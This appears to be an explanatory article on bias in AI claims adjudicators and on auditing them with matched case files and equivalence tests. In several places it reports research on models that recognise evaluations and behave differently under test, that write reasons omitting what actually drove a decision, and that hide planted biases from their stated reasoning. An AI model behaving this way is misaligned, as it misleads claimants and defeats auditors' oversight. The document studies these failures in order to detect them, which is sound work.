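
AI adjudicators should not always copy human judgments of cause. Suppose a corroded pipe bursts while a tenant's washing machine, which the lease forbids, is draining through it, and neither the corrosion nor the machine would have caused a flood alone. An adjudicator that names the tenant as the cause because he broke the lease is judging blame rather than cause. If the policy excludes damage from corrosion, the insurer still needs to know whether corrosion caused the flood. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025)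 also notes that people more readily name someone who acted than someone who failed to act. An adjudicator that copies this habit may blame the tenant and overlook the landlord who ignored the corrosion.

Newer models may be better than people at some of this reasoning. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) examines "explaining away", in which finding one sufficient cause of an event makes other causes less likely. For example, if investigators find that a junction box failed and started the fire, suspicion of the policyholder should fall. Most of the models strongly lowered their estimates for the other causes, while people did so only weakly. This would help counter the error that Cowley and Colyer found in mock jurors, who thought of fewer alternative explanations once they knew of a conviction. However, irrelevant content made the models' reasoning strategies more varied, so their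 advantage may be smaller when a file contains a lot of gossip.

### Sympathetic circumstances and induced anger

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models moral dilemmas in which one option broke a rule. They varied the dilemmas by describing the suffering more vividly, replacing a stranger with a relative, or spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule. Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking option. Spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on most models, but among 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas, replacing a stranger with a relative had the largest effect, at about 12 points.

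Newer OpenAI and Anthropic models shifted less than their predecessors, which is encouraging for legal uses. But across the 22 models, those that followed rules most firmly in the plain version shifted about as much as the others. A vendor's demonstration that a tool applies the rules strictly to bare facts is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to a claimant whose child is ill. Sauter and Schirmer asked the models what someone should do, so their results bear more on whether a model would excuse an exaggerated claim than on whether it would detect one.

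In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect with anger. They induced emotions in a small model, Qwen3-4B, through the prompt or by directly altering the numbers it computes internally. Anger made the model assign harsher punishments in short accounts of injuries and crimes, and disgust made it condemn moral violations more strongly.

In another of their experiments, which is closer to fact-finding, the model read balanced evidence about a possible violation and one cue about the person's role or social category that pointed towards guilt or innocence. Neither anger nor sadness reliably made it follow the cue. So in this model, anger increased punishment without detectably increasing reliance on stereotypes. Similarly, among Cheung and Lagnado's participants, character had a more lasting effect on punishment than on judgments of guilt.

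The experimenters induced the anger themselves, so the study doesn't show that an upsetting photograph or a cruel act described in the file would have the same effect. But it gives buyers a reason to keep emotional language out of a tool's instructions. Tak and colleagues found that letting models reason before answering made their choices more consistent but also more sensitive to induced emotion. Telling a model that it is "outraged by insurance cheats" could therefore do more harm if the model reasons before answering.

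### Where these effects might come from

One possible source of these biases is the human text on which models train. Novels, news reports and court opinions often describe guilty people as bad in other ways, and a model that predicts text well will learn the association. Lehr and colleagues think the face bias most likely came from language, because writers' descriptions of trustworthy and untrustworthy people reflect the same bias. GPT-4o couldn't identify the test faces or their source, and its bias extended to monkey faces, which suggests that it had learned a general pattern. However, Lehr and colleagues can't rule out that it learned the pattern from other faces labelled with traits. The evidence is indirect, because nobody in these experiments retrained a model without the suspect text to see whether the bias disappeared.

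The results on intention don't fit this explanation well. Pretrained models have already learned from enormous amounts of human writing, yet the three tested barely showed the Knobe effect. They may have learned the association without showing it in their answers, because models trained only to continue text often answer rating questions badly. If so, fine-tuning may have revealed a bias that was already there.

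Another possible explanation is training that rewards moral disapproval. It has the most direct support, because comparing pretrained and fine-tuned models isolates a stage of training. The comparison doesn't show which part of fine-tuning was responsible. People who rate answers may prefer ones that condemn wrongdoing, or the models may have become better at giving human-like ratings. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) adds some circumstantial evidence. The models it tested predicted more intervention against people who break social norms than occurs among humans, and recommended more confrontational responses. All the open-source models overrated how wrong the behaviour was, while the closed ones, except Claude, were close to human ratings. However, a model that disapproves more strongly of conduct isn't necessarily more likely to believe that someone did it.

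Fine-tuning can also reduce bias. Lee and colleagues credit fine-tuning for the models' relative stability on race and gender, and Lehr and colleagues give a similar explanation for why models resist gender stereotypes while judging character from faces. Both groups conclude that developers have corrected the biases that attract public attention and left others in place. If they are right, a vendor's good results on race and gender are poor evidence that its model is unbiased about convictions, feuds or affairs.

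The last possible mechanism is coherence-seeking, which means interpreting each new piece of evidence to fit the story so far. If a file opens with the policyholder's fraud conviction, the model might read his vague answer about the heater as evasive and his calm phone call to the insurer as cold. The two readings seem to support each other, although both depend on the conviction. Most language models process a file in order, so an early remark can affect how they represent everything after it. This makes coherence-seeking plausible but doesn't show that models do it.

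Lee and colleagues found that reasoning changed even when the conclusion didn't. Coherence-seeking would explain this, but so could a single overreaction to a feud. A separate study, *Make LLMs See Like Investigators, Not Just Think More* (Lee, Kang and Shin, 2026), tested ten models on murder mysteries and found that they identified the culprit more accurately when they used investigators' techniques for comparing hypotheses. Setting out the hypotheses in a structured way accounted for 89% of the improvement beyond what came from filtering the information. That fits the idea that models otherwise settle on one story too soon, though structure could help for other reasons, such as making a model check every suspect.

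Moving the conviction from the first page of a file to the last would be a more direct test. If coherence-seeking affects the model's judgment, the model should reach a harsher conclusion when the conviction is on the first page, and it should rate the ambiguous items that follow as more incriminating. If it rates those items the same in both versions but still reaches a harsher conclusion than it does without the conviction, it is probably giving the conviction too much weight directly.

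## Auditing an AI adjudicator with matched case files

An insurer can learn much more about how a particular tool will decide its claims by testing the tool on its own files than from tests that use murder mysteries or computer-generated faces, which are weak evidence for this purpose. An auditor prepares matched case files from real claims, runs each version through the tool many times, and compares the decisions. Suppose an insurer wants to audit an AI adjudicator that decides doubtful claims for stolen property.

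### Choose one question and collect close cases

The auditor starts by writing down one question, the legal test for answering it, and the items the insurer has barred from consideration. Here the question is whether the claim is fraudulent, the test is whether fraud is more likely than not, and the barred item is an old conviction for dishonesty. Auditing only the final payment would mix this question with others where different items may be allowed.

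The auditor then collects closed files in which the decision could have gone either way, because clear-cut files can hide a large effect. In *Evaluation Ethics of LLMs in Legal Domain*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the facts of 11 Chinese criminal judgments and varied the defendant's sex. GPT-4 convicted every defendant, but it sentenced the men to an average of 99.6 months in prison and the women to 53.4. The sample is very small, and GPT-4 is an old model.

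To find close cases, the auditor can remove the character information from a large batch of closed files, run each one through the tool ten or twenty times, and keep those that the tool denies in 20% to 80% of runs. The main audit should use new runs, because some files will have landed in that range by chance and reusing the first runs would bias the comparison.

An effect measured only on close cases may not be the same size across all claims. If one claim in ten is close and a conviction raises the denial rate among those by eight percentage points, the rise across all claims could be less than one point. The audit report should state which claims the figure describes.

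### Write the versions

Each file needs a bad version, a neutral version and a good version. The auditor might add one of these sentences to the handler's notes, in the same place each time:

| Version | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Bad | In 2018 a court convicted the claimant of buying goods with a stolen bank card. |
| Neutral | In 2018 the claimant changed from paying by cheque to paying by monthly bank transfer. |
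| Good | In 2018 the claimant found a stranger's bank card and handed it to the police. |

All three sentences have 15 words. The neutral one is included because language models react to changes that should make no difference. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) had the model DeepSeek-R1 answer 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, but rewording a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of bias. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. When they used harmless rewording as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect, and none of the five involved gender.

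The length of the neutral text matters too. On two of three treatment questions, a small Llama model changed its answer about 5% or 6% of the time when Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the prompt, and 13% or 14% of the time when they reworded 60%. If one case file includes a long paragraph about a conviction, the matched file therefore needs an equally long paragraph about a neutral subject.

Running the identical file repeatedly helps check for chance variation, but it can't replace the neutral version. In the same reanalysis, 14 of 24 comparisons showed more change than repeated runs of an unaltered prompt, but only 2 of those 14 showed more change than rewording produced.

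Those tests mostly counted changes in either direction. An audit that subtracts one denial rate from another is less affected by the problem, because random changes up and down tend to cancel. The neutral version mainly removes any consistent effect of adding a note, such as the tool treating files with more background notes as more suspicious. A second neutral version, with a sentence on another dull subject, lets the auditor check this. The two neutral versions should have nearly the same denial rate, and if they don't, the differences involving the conviction aren't trustworthy either.

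The good-character version shows whether the tool rewards good character as well as punishing bad character. If mentioning a kind act from 2018 lowers the denial rate by five percentage points, claimants whose files mention no good deeds are at a disadvantage, even though their files contain nothing bad about them.

The auditor should also vary whose character the sentence describes. In one set of files the conviction belongs to the claimant, and in another it belongs to a neighbour who appears only because the police noted her address. If denials rise as much for the neighbour's conviction as for the claimant's, the tool is probably reacting to any mention of crime. In a third set the conviction belongs to the insurer's investigator. If denials fall in that set, the tool may be ruling against whoever looks worse, although the insurer's rules might let the tool weigh the investigator's honesty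 as a witness.

In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues used a similar reversal. They asked models for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. In one version, the user promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain figure, and in the other, if it was below. Most models' estimates shifted in the direction that would trigger the donation. Both versions mentioned the donation, so the mention alone couldn't explain the difference.

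### Add a case where the item is permitted

A tool can pass all these comparisons by ignoring almost everything in the file, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to do when it gave nearly every defendant the same rating. The auditor therefore also needs control files in which the same conviction should matter. Suppose the insurer's application form asked about convictions in the previous ten years, the claimant answered "none", and the tool has to decide whether that answer was true. It should find the answer false nearly every time when the file contains the bad sentence, and should have no reason to when the file contains the neutral one.

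Yang and colleagues checked that their method could detect a real effect by swapping the patient's gender and asking two Llama models whether the patient was male. The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one. They also raised the patient's age by one year, which should not affect the answer, and found that it changed hardly more than it did from rewording alone.

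A tool that responds to the conviction in the control files and ignores it in the fraud files is doing what the insurer wants. If the tool ignores the conviction in both, the vendor may have trained it to avoid the subject, or the tool may not have read that part of the file. Either way, its good result on the fraud files is no evidence that it can distinguish permitted uses of the conviction from forbidden ones.

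The control should also include some harder cases, because an untrue answer on a form is easy to spot. If the rules let the tool treat an unpaid fraud debt as a motive, the auditor can add files that include such a debt and ask two experienced handlers beforehand how much it should affect the decision.

### Record the probability, verdict, amount and refusals

For each run, the auditor records four results separately: the probability of fraud, the verdict, the amount awarded, and whether the tool declined to answer. A single score would mix up two different faults. Invented averages for three tools show why:

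| What the conviction does | Probability of fraud, neutral and bad | Denials, neutral and bad |
|---|---|---|
| Changes what the tool believes | 44% and 50% | 30% and 38% |
| Lowers the proof it requires | 44% and 44% | 30% and 38% |
| Changes belief without yet changing decisions | 44% and 47% | 30% and 30% |

In the first row, the conviction has affected the finding of fact. The insurer has barred the tool from using the conviction, so any rise in the probability of fraud is contamination. The rise is also reasoning prejudice if it is larger than the conviction justifies as evidence, but establishing that takes other data. In the second row, the tool gives fraud no higher a probability than before but denies more claims, which is moral prejudice. To confirm this, the auditor can check whether, among runs of the same file in which the tool gave the same probability, say 48%, it denied the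 claim more often in the bad version.

An auditor who looked only at verdicts would miss the pattern in the third row. Yang and colleagues found an example when the model Qwen3-32B read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography to describe a woman moved the model's internal scores steadily towards "nurse". But the answer changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than after rewording, because most scores were far from the dividing line. In a batch of closer cases, the same shift would change more decisions.

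Asking for a probability before the verdict can change the verdict, because the model may produce one that fits the number. One solution is to do the main runs with the tool exactly as the insurer uses it, then do a second batch that asks for a probability after the verdict. Even then, the stated probability may not reflect how the model reached the verdict. Reading probabilities directly from the model avoids some of this difficulty, but many vendors of closed models don't provide that access.

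The amount needs its own column because a tool could approve claims from people with and without convictions at the same rate but award less to those with convictions. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern when it convicted everyone but gave the men sentences nearly twice as long.

### Calculate the effect

For each file, the auditor subtracts the denial rate in the neutral version from the denial rate in the bad version. The effect is the average of these differences:

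effect = average over files of (bad-version rate − neutral-version rate)

Suppose there are 40 files, with 50 runs of each version. The tool denies 30% of neutral runs and 38% of bad-character ones, so the average effect is 8 percentage points. The standard deviation of the differences between files, a measure of their spread, is 16 points. The standard error, which measures how uncertain the average is, equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of files, or 16/√40, which is about 2.5 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average, from about 3 to 13 points.

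The auditor should look at each file's difference as well as the average. An average rise of 8 points could mean that every file moved a little, or that eight files rose by 40 points and the other 32 did not move, which would give almost exactly the same average and spread. In the second case, it would be useful to find out what the eight files have in common. Perhaps the claimant's word is the only evidence of the theft in all of them.

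The insurer wants to know how the tool will treat other doubtful claims, and it has tested only 40, so the 2,000 runs of each version can't be treated as 2,000 separate observations. Another thousand runs of one burglary claim would improve the estimate for that claim but provide no information about other claims. Treating every run as a separate observation would give a standard error of about 1.5 points instead of 2.5. With 500 runs per file, it would fall below 0.5, and the interval would narrow to between 7 and 9 points, although the insurer would have tested no additional claims.

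*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends averaging a language model's repeated answers to each question and calculating the standard error from those averages, because the repeated answers aren't independent. In one widely used reading test that groups many questions under each passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Hu and colleagues likewise grouped their standard errors by judgment, because the many versions of one judgment are identical except for the varied detail.

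*GYROval* (2026) gives a formula for how much information is lost when runs are grouped by file. If a file has *m* runs and the correlation between runs of the same file is *ρ*, the variance is 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1) times what it would be for independent runs. With 50 runs per file and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 25.5 times as large, so 2,000 runs are worth about 78 independent ones. *GYROval* also cites advice that a common method of correcting for grouping understates the error when there are fewer than about 50 groups. Forty files fall slightly short of that, which is a reason to work from the 40 differences directly and to treat a result close to the threshold with caution.

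Repeated runs are still useful, up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, where answers are either right or wrong, using two runs per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and using six reduces it by five-ninths, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. In the theft audit, unlimited runs could not bring the standard error below about 2.0 points, while doubling the number of files would bring it down to 1.8.

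Some auditors reduce the variation by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Miller advises against this unless the low setting is the one under study. A tool that denies a claim 55% of the time at its normal setting may deny it every time at zero, which makes a near tie look like a firm refusal. The audit should use the same temperature as the insurer.

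### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

Suppose the vendor audits only 10 files and finds the same 8-point rise and the same spread. The standard error is now 5.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 19. Because the small sample widens the interval to include zero, the vendor can truthfully report "no significant difference", but the data fit a rise of 16 points as well as they fit no rise.

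This mistake is also common among scientists. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost all of which relied on a non-significant result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe the mistake as still widespread despite decades of warnings. It occurs in AI research too. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which concerns claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, notes that at the sample sizes it examined, non-significant results were often due only to imprecise measurement.

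An equivalence test puts the burden the other way round. The auditor first sets a tolerance, the largest effect that the insurer would accept, and the tool passes only if the data rule out anything larger. With a tolerance of 3 points and the usual 5% risk of passing a tool that should fail, the auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval and checks whether all of it lies between −3 and +3. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two tests, one for each end, with a 5% risk in each.)

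*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) uses this test in a procedure for auditing insurers' prices. A system passes if the interval is entirely inside the tolerance and fails if it is entirely outside. Otherwise the result is "insufficient information", which doesn't count as a pass. The table applies this rule to the theft claims, with a standard deviation of 16 points throughout.

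| Files | Observed rise in denials | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 points | −1.3 to 17.3 | Insufficient information |
| 40 | 8 points | 3.7 to 12.3 | Fail |
| 40 | 0 points | −4.3 to 4.3 | Insufficient information |
| 244 | 0 points | −1.7 to 1.7 | Pass |

In the third row, the tool denied the same share of claims in both versions and still did not pass. With this much variation between files, an audit of 40 can show that a tool is bad, but not that it is good. The second row is a narrow fail, since the 95% interval starts just below 3. The auditor therefore has to choose the interval, the tolerance and the main comparison before seeing any results, because anyone choosing them afterwards could determine the verdict.

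The figure of 244 comes from a formula in Lakens, adapted for paired versions:

files needed = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (standard deviation / tolerance)²

The first number, 1.645, reflects the 5% risk of a wrong pass. The second, 1.282, gives a tool with no effect an 80% chance of passing. With a standard deviation of 16 and a tolerance of 3, the result is 8.56 × 28.4, or about 244 files. A tool with a true effect of one point is still acceptable, but showing this takes about 396 files.

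Those are large numbers for a small insurer. Raising the tolerance to 5 points would reduce 244 to 88. More runs per file would also reduce the 244, but even unlimited runs could not bring it below about 159. Several insurers using the same tool could pool their files, or the vendor could do the audit under supervision. The insurer should estimate the standard deviation from a pilot of 20 or 30 files, not guess it from a textbook formula. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* found that using the changes observed between paired answers altered the required sample by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7. The pilot's estimate will be rough, so the auditor can add a margin.

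If the rules bar the conviction, the permitted effect is zero, but the audit still needs a tolerance, such as 3 points, because no audit can show that an effect is exactly zero. An insurer that refused to set one could never pass a tool, or would go back to passing any tool whose effect wasn't statistically significant. The tolerance is the size of effect that the audit must be able to rule out. If the auditor detects a smaller effect, it is still a fault for the vendor to correct.

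Tomek and colleagues say there is no universal rule for setting the figure and recommend justifying it by its consequences. If 1,000 people with old convictions make doubtful claims each year, 3 points means up to 30 people denied because of their past, and 8 points means up to 80. Few official figures are available as a guide. Huang and Hooker cite a draft Colorado regulation on insurance that uses a 5% gap in price between racial groups, but a 5% higher premium does much less harm than a false finding of fraud. Three points is defensible for an insurer with this volume of claims, but a criminal court would want a lower figure.

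An audit that tests many details also needs to account for chance findings. If an auditor tries ten irrelevant details and counts any result with a one-in-ten probability of arising by chance, on average one detail will appear to affect the decision even if none does. Hu and colleagues checked whether each model had more significant results than chance would produce. An insurer that cares mainly about convictions can name them as the main test in advance and treat the other results as leads to follow up.

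### Count the refusals

Models sometimes decline to answer, and auditors often exclude those runs. In *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments*, Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025) had two older models sentence people for theft under Polish law. In their comparison of men and women, one model gave usable answers to 565 of 600 prompts and the other to 560. They left out the rest, which included refusals and nonsensical replies. Excluding these runs is harmless only if the missing answers would have resembled the ones that remain.

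Suppose 100 runs of the neutral version produce 30 denials and 70 approvals. In 100 runs of the bad version, the tool denies 24 claims, approves 62 and refuses to decide 14 that it would otherwise have denied. Excluding the refusals gives a denial rate of 24 out of 86, or 28%, so the tool seems to deny people with convictions slightly less often. Counting the refusals as denials gives a rate of 38%, which is 8 points higher than in the neutral version.

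The auditor can't know how the tool would have decided the cases it refused, but can calculate the effect twice, counting every refusal first as an approval and then as a denial. Here the results are −6 and +8 points, so the audit hasn't settled the question. If the tool sends 14% of these claimants, and nobody else, to a human queue, the refusals also make those people wait longer because of their convictions.

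Models may refuse requests more often in legal work than in other uses. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four models small enough for a court or law firm to run on its own computers, using harmless requests on subjects such as violence and crime. Adding that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a supreme court typically made refusals 2 to 20 times as common, though one model, Qwen 3, hardly ever refused. With 30 real legal documents in English, saying that the user worked for a supreme court raised one model's refusals from 3 to 16. The effect was much weaker in German than in French.

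An audit should therefore use the insurer's actual instructions and language, because changing either could alter who gets a decision. The auditor should also read a sample of the answers. Kucherenko and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, which they acknowledge misses indirect refusals, such as a page of general remarks without a verdict.

### Stop the tool from recognising the test

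Published test cases are a poor choice for an audit because, like the war-crimes appeal, they may be in the model's training text. Even a new case can be too familiar in form. Two short stories identical except for the defendant's race look like a bias test to anyone who has read a few. According to *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), models may respond differently to such material simply because bias tests in their training text differ from ordinary text, even if the models are unaware of being tested. The cause matters little to a buyer, because either way the tool behaves better in the audit than it will in actual use.

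Models can also recognise tests when asked to. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models records of test sessions and of real use, and asked which was which. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the closed models, the newest from each company did best. Models might not use this ability when nobody raises the subject. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which suppressing the internal signals of test awareness changed models' safety-related behaviour, so an auditor can't assume that recognition is harmless.

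Real closed files with one added sentence should be harder to recognise as tests than invented stories, though nobody seems to have measured this for claims decisions. The auditor can make recognition less likely by sending each version through the ordinary claims queue in a separate session, mixed with live work. The audit results must not reach the claimants. An auditor can use software released by Li and colleagues to measure how often a model distinguishes the test files from genuine ones.

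They also found that a record's style affects how test-like it seems. Differences between the models that wrote the real-use records accounted for about 11% of the variation in the scores. The same person or model should therefore write the good, neutral and bad sentences. If a claims handler wrote the neutral notes and a chatbot wrote the bad ones, the tool might be responding to the chatbot's prose.

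### Keep the real evidence the same

A sentence about character often contains other information. If the good version of an arson file says that the policyholder is a volunteer firefighter, it also implies that he knows how fires start and spread. Heavy drinking, used in the bad version, makes an accidental kitchen fire more likely, so a fair tool might approve the claim more readily. "Convicted of staging a burglary" is a poor choice for the theft audit if the current claim describes an identical burglary, because the matching method is then evidence about who did it.

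Struniawski and colleagues varied the value of the stolen item in their experiment and treated it as irrelevant to the sentence. But the size of the loss is an obvious measure of the harm done, so a longer sentence for a more expensive theft needn't be a bias.

Yang and colleagues argue that the problem never disappears, because any fact has to be put into words and the words always imply something extra. A practical response is to write each item in several ways. The conviction could appear as a line in a database, a remark by a handler and a sentence in a police report. If denials rise by about 8 points with every version, the conviction is the likely cause. If they rise only with the handler's remark, the tool may be responding to the handler's evident suspicion. Before the auditor runs the cases, two people who don't know the purpose of the audit should read each pair of versions and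 list everything a reasonable person might infer from the difference. The auditor can then rewrite any sentence that supports an inference, other than the barred one, about the disputed event.

### Repeat the audit when the vendor changes the model

A vendor can replace the model behind a tool overnight, sometimes without telling customers. If the auditor ran the neutral case files on Monday and the bad-character files on Thursday, an update on Wednesday could create or hide a difference between them. Running the files in random order spreads the effect of any update evenly across both sets. Huang and Hooker recommend submitting all requests within a short period, recording the time and model version for each, and keeping a complete copy of the data with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes.

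The result applies only to the version the auditor tested, with the instructions it had at the time. The insurer's contract should require notice of any change to the model, and the insurer should repeat the audit before letting a new version decide claims. The auditor also needs new files periodically, because a vendor that has seen the old ones can adjust the tool to pass on them. An audit that reused those files would then not show how the tool handles other claims.

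## Checking whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An audit with matched case files can show that an old conviction raises an insurer's denial rate, but a claimant who loses usually sees only the opinion that came with the decision. Suppose the policyholder in the arson file reads that his account of the evening was vague and that investigators found no fault in the wiring. The opinion doesn't mention his fraud conviction. Neither he nor a manager who reviews the opinion can tell from it whether the conviction played a part.

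A language model writes its stated reasons the way it writes everything else, by producing words that fit what came before. The legal opinions in its training text justify decisions with evidence and rules, so it has learned to write similar justifications. This process does not guarantee that the justification matches what caused the decision.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) gives an example from lending. Claude Sonnet 4 received two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing debts that were too high relative to income, and approved the other on the ground that good credit outweighed the same debts. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who read only that one.

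### A two-by-two check

The auditor needs to check whether the character information changed the outcome in each pair of matched files, and whether the stated reasons mentioned it. For example, an insurer could run 400 doubtful theft claims through its tool twice, once with a neutral sentence added and once with a sentence about the claimant's old conviction.

| | Reasons mention the conviction | Reasons don't mention it | Total |
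|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome changed | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Outcome stayed the same | 45 | 315 | 360 |
| Total | 50 | 350 | 400 |

The dangerous cases are the 35 pairs where the outcome changed and the reasons don't mention the conviction. If an opinion relies openly on the conviction, the claimant can object that the insurer's rules bar it, but the reasons in these cases give the claimant no basis for that objection.

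A reviewer who read only the opinions would pick out the 50 that mention the conviction. The outcome changed in 5 of those 50 pairs and in 35 of the other 350, which is 10% of each group. So in this example, knowing whether an opinion mentions the conviction doesn't help the reviewer find the claims where it changed the outcome.

Some of the 40 changes are probably due to chance, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations, like its answers, can vary between identical runs. Suppose that in 34 of the changed pairs the tool denied only the version with the conviction, and in the other 6 it denied only the neutral version. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in 100,000 audits. But if chance caused about 6 changes in each direction, the conviction explains only about 28 of the 40. In the other 12, the conviction didn't change the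 decision, so the opinions had no such influence to disclose. Even if all five opinions that mention the conviction are among the 28, about 23 opinions left it out when it had changed the decision.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as a mention. A tool may repeat the conviction in a summary of the file without giving it as a reason. Arcuschin and colleagues count a statement that something is "not a factor" as a mention, but an insurer should count such statements separately. If, in pairs where the outcome changed, a tool often writes that it gave the conviction no weight, that is worse than not mentioning the conviction, because it falsely reassures claimants.

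An auditor can learn more from the opinions by comparing the two from a changed pair. If one describes the claimant's account as "brief" and the other describes the identical account as "evasive", the conviction probably affected how the adjudicator assessed that account.

### How often models mention what influenced them

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2023 and showed that hints in a prompt, such as a suggested answer, could change a model's answers without appearing in its step-by-step explanations (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). Those models are now obsolete, and newer reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, which might have solved the problem.

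In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model's written reasoning often leaves out something that changed its answer. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of those cases and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so the length and apparent care of an AI adjudicator's opinion are not evidence that it gives the real reasons.

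Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models mentioned the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A keyword count found mentions in about 87.5% of the models' working but in only 28.6% of their answers. This is a problem for claimants, who normally see the answer but not the working. Keyword counts are crude, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 59 points.

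In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied hiring decisions, which are more realistic than exam questions with hints. When the prompt was simple, an instruction not to discriminate kept the models nearly unbiased. When the prompt also described a real company's culture or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. Its reasoning didn't mention race or gender as a factor in any of them.

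Whether a model discloses what influenced its answer also depends on where the information appears. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool. When an answer followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to write that they were tailoring the answer if the preference came from the returned material. They were also less likely to do so if they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than if a summary stated it.

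Character information often reaches a claims tool in this way, as a line in a database record or a handler's remark. The size of the effect may differ between preferences and convictions. But the obvious remedies worked poorly. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between messages and returned material in only seven of the 15 models, and telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it.

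A model can also mention an influence in its explanation and still be affected by it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) asked older models to choose the better of two texts, one labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, and then swapped the labels. When the texts were factual answers, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its explanations, but swapping the labels still shifted its choices by 37 percentage points. When the texts were creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates.

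Some evidence also favours stated reasons. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision in a similar case. They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, with other AI models as the observers. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the observers' errors and helped more than explanations written by a different model that had reached the same answer.

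However, 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every observer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

Mayne and colleagues don't think most of the misleading explanations conceal prejudice. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were most misleading about education and occupation, and no worse than usual about race, sex and age. Models may just be bad at describing complicated decisions. An insurer can therefore learn from the tool's opinions whether it has misunderstood a policy term, for example, but can't use them to rule out the influence of a conviction.

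### Searching for influences nobody listed

The two-by-two check covers only the attributes an auditor thought to test. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for others. An AI model reads about 30 sample cases and suggests attributes that might affect the decision. Their program then creates versions of many cases with each attribute added or removed, and looks for lopsided changes like the 34 and 6 in the theft example. It discards any attribute cited in the reasons for more than 30% of the changed pairs.

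The program tested seven models on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. It found known gender and race biases, as well as some biases that earlier manual work hadn't covered, such as a preference for loan applications written in a formal tone. In the religion example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

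To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain attributes and hide this in its reasoning. The program detected 85% of these planted biases. It can't detect bias involving an attribute that nobody suggests, so an insurer should add its own candidates, such as unpaid debts or swearing on a recorded call. The 30% cut-off is also too lenient for barred information, because a conviction that appears in the reasons for 40% of changed pairs is still missing from the other 60%.

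### Does the finding follow from the tool's own answers?

Another check compares a tool's overall finding with its answers to the narrower questions on which that finding should depend. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, provide definitions that an auditor can adapt:

- Intention means that the person did the act deliberately, whether or not they wanted the result.
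- Foreknowledge means that the person knew the act could lead to the harm, or should have foreseen it.
- Control means that the person had a practical way to prevent the harm.

Yu and colleagues also include whether the person acted freely and whether they had a duty to prevent the harm.

Suppose a policyholder left a heater on and his house burned down. He may have left it on deliberately to stop the pipes from freezing, he could have switched it off, and perhaps he should have foreseen a fire. If the policy excludes only fires that the policyholder meant to cause, none of this justifies refusing the claim. The auditor therefore has to also ask whether he meant to burn the house down, and take the rule for combining the answers from the policy, not from a psychological theory of blame.

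The auditor asks each question and requests the overall decision in separate sessions, so that one answer can't influence another. These invented results come from 100 runs of each question. Both tools gave the same results for the neutral version.

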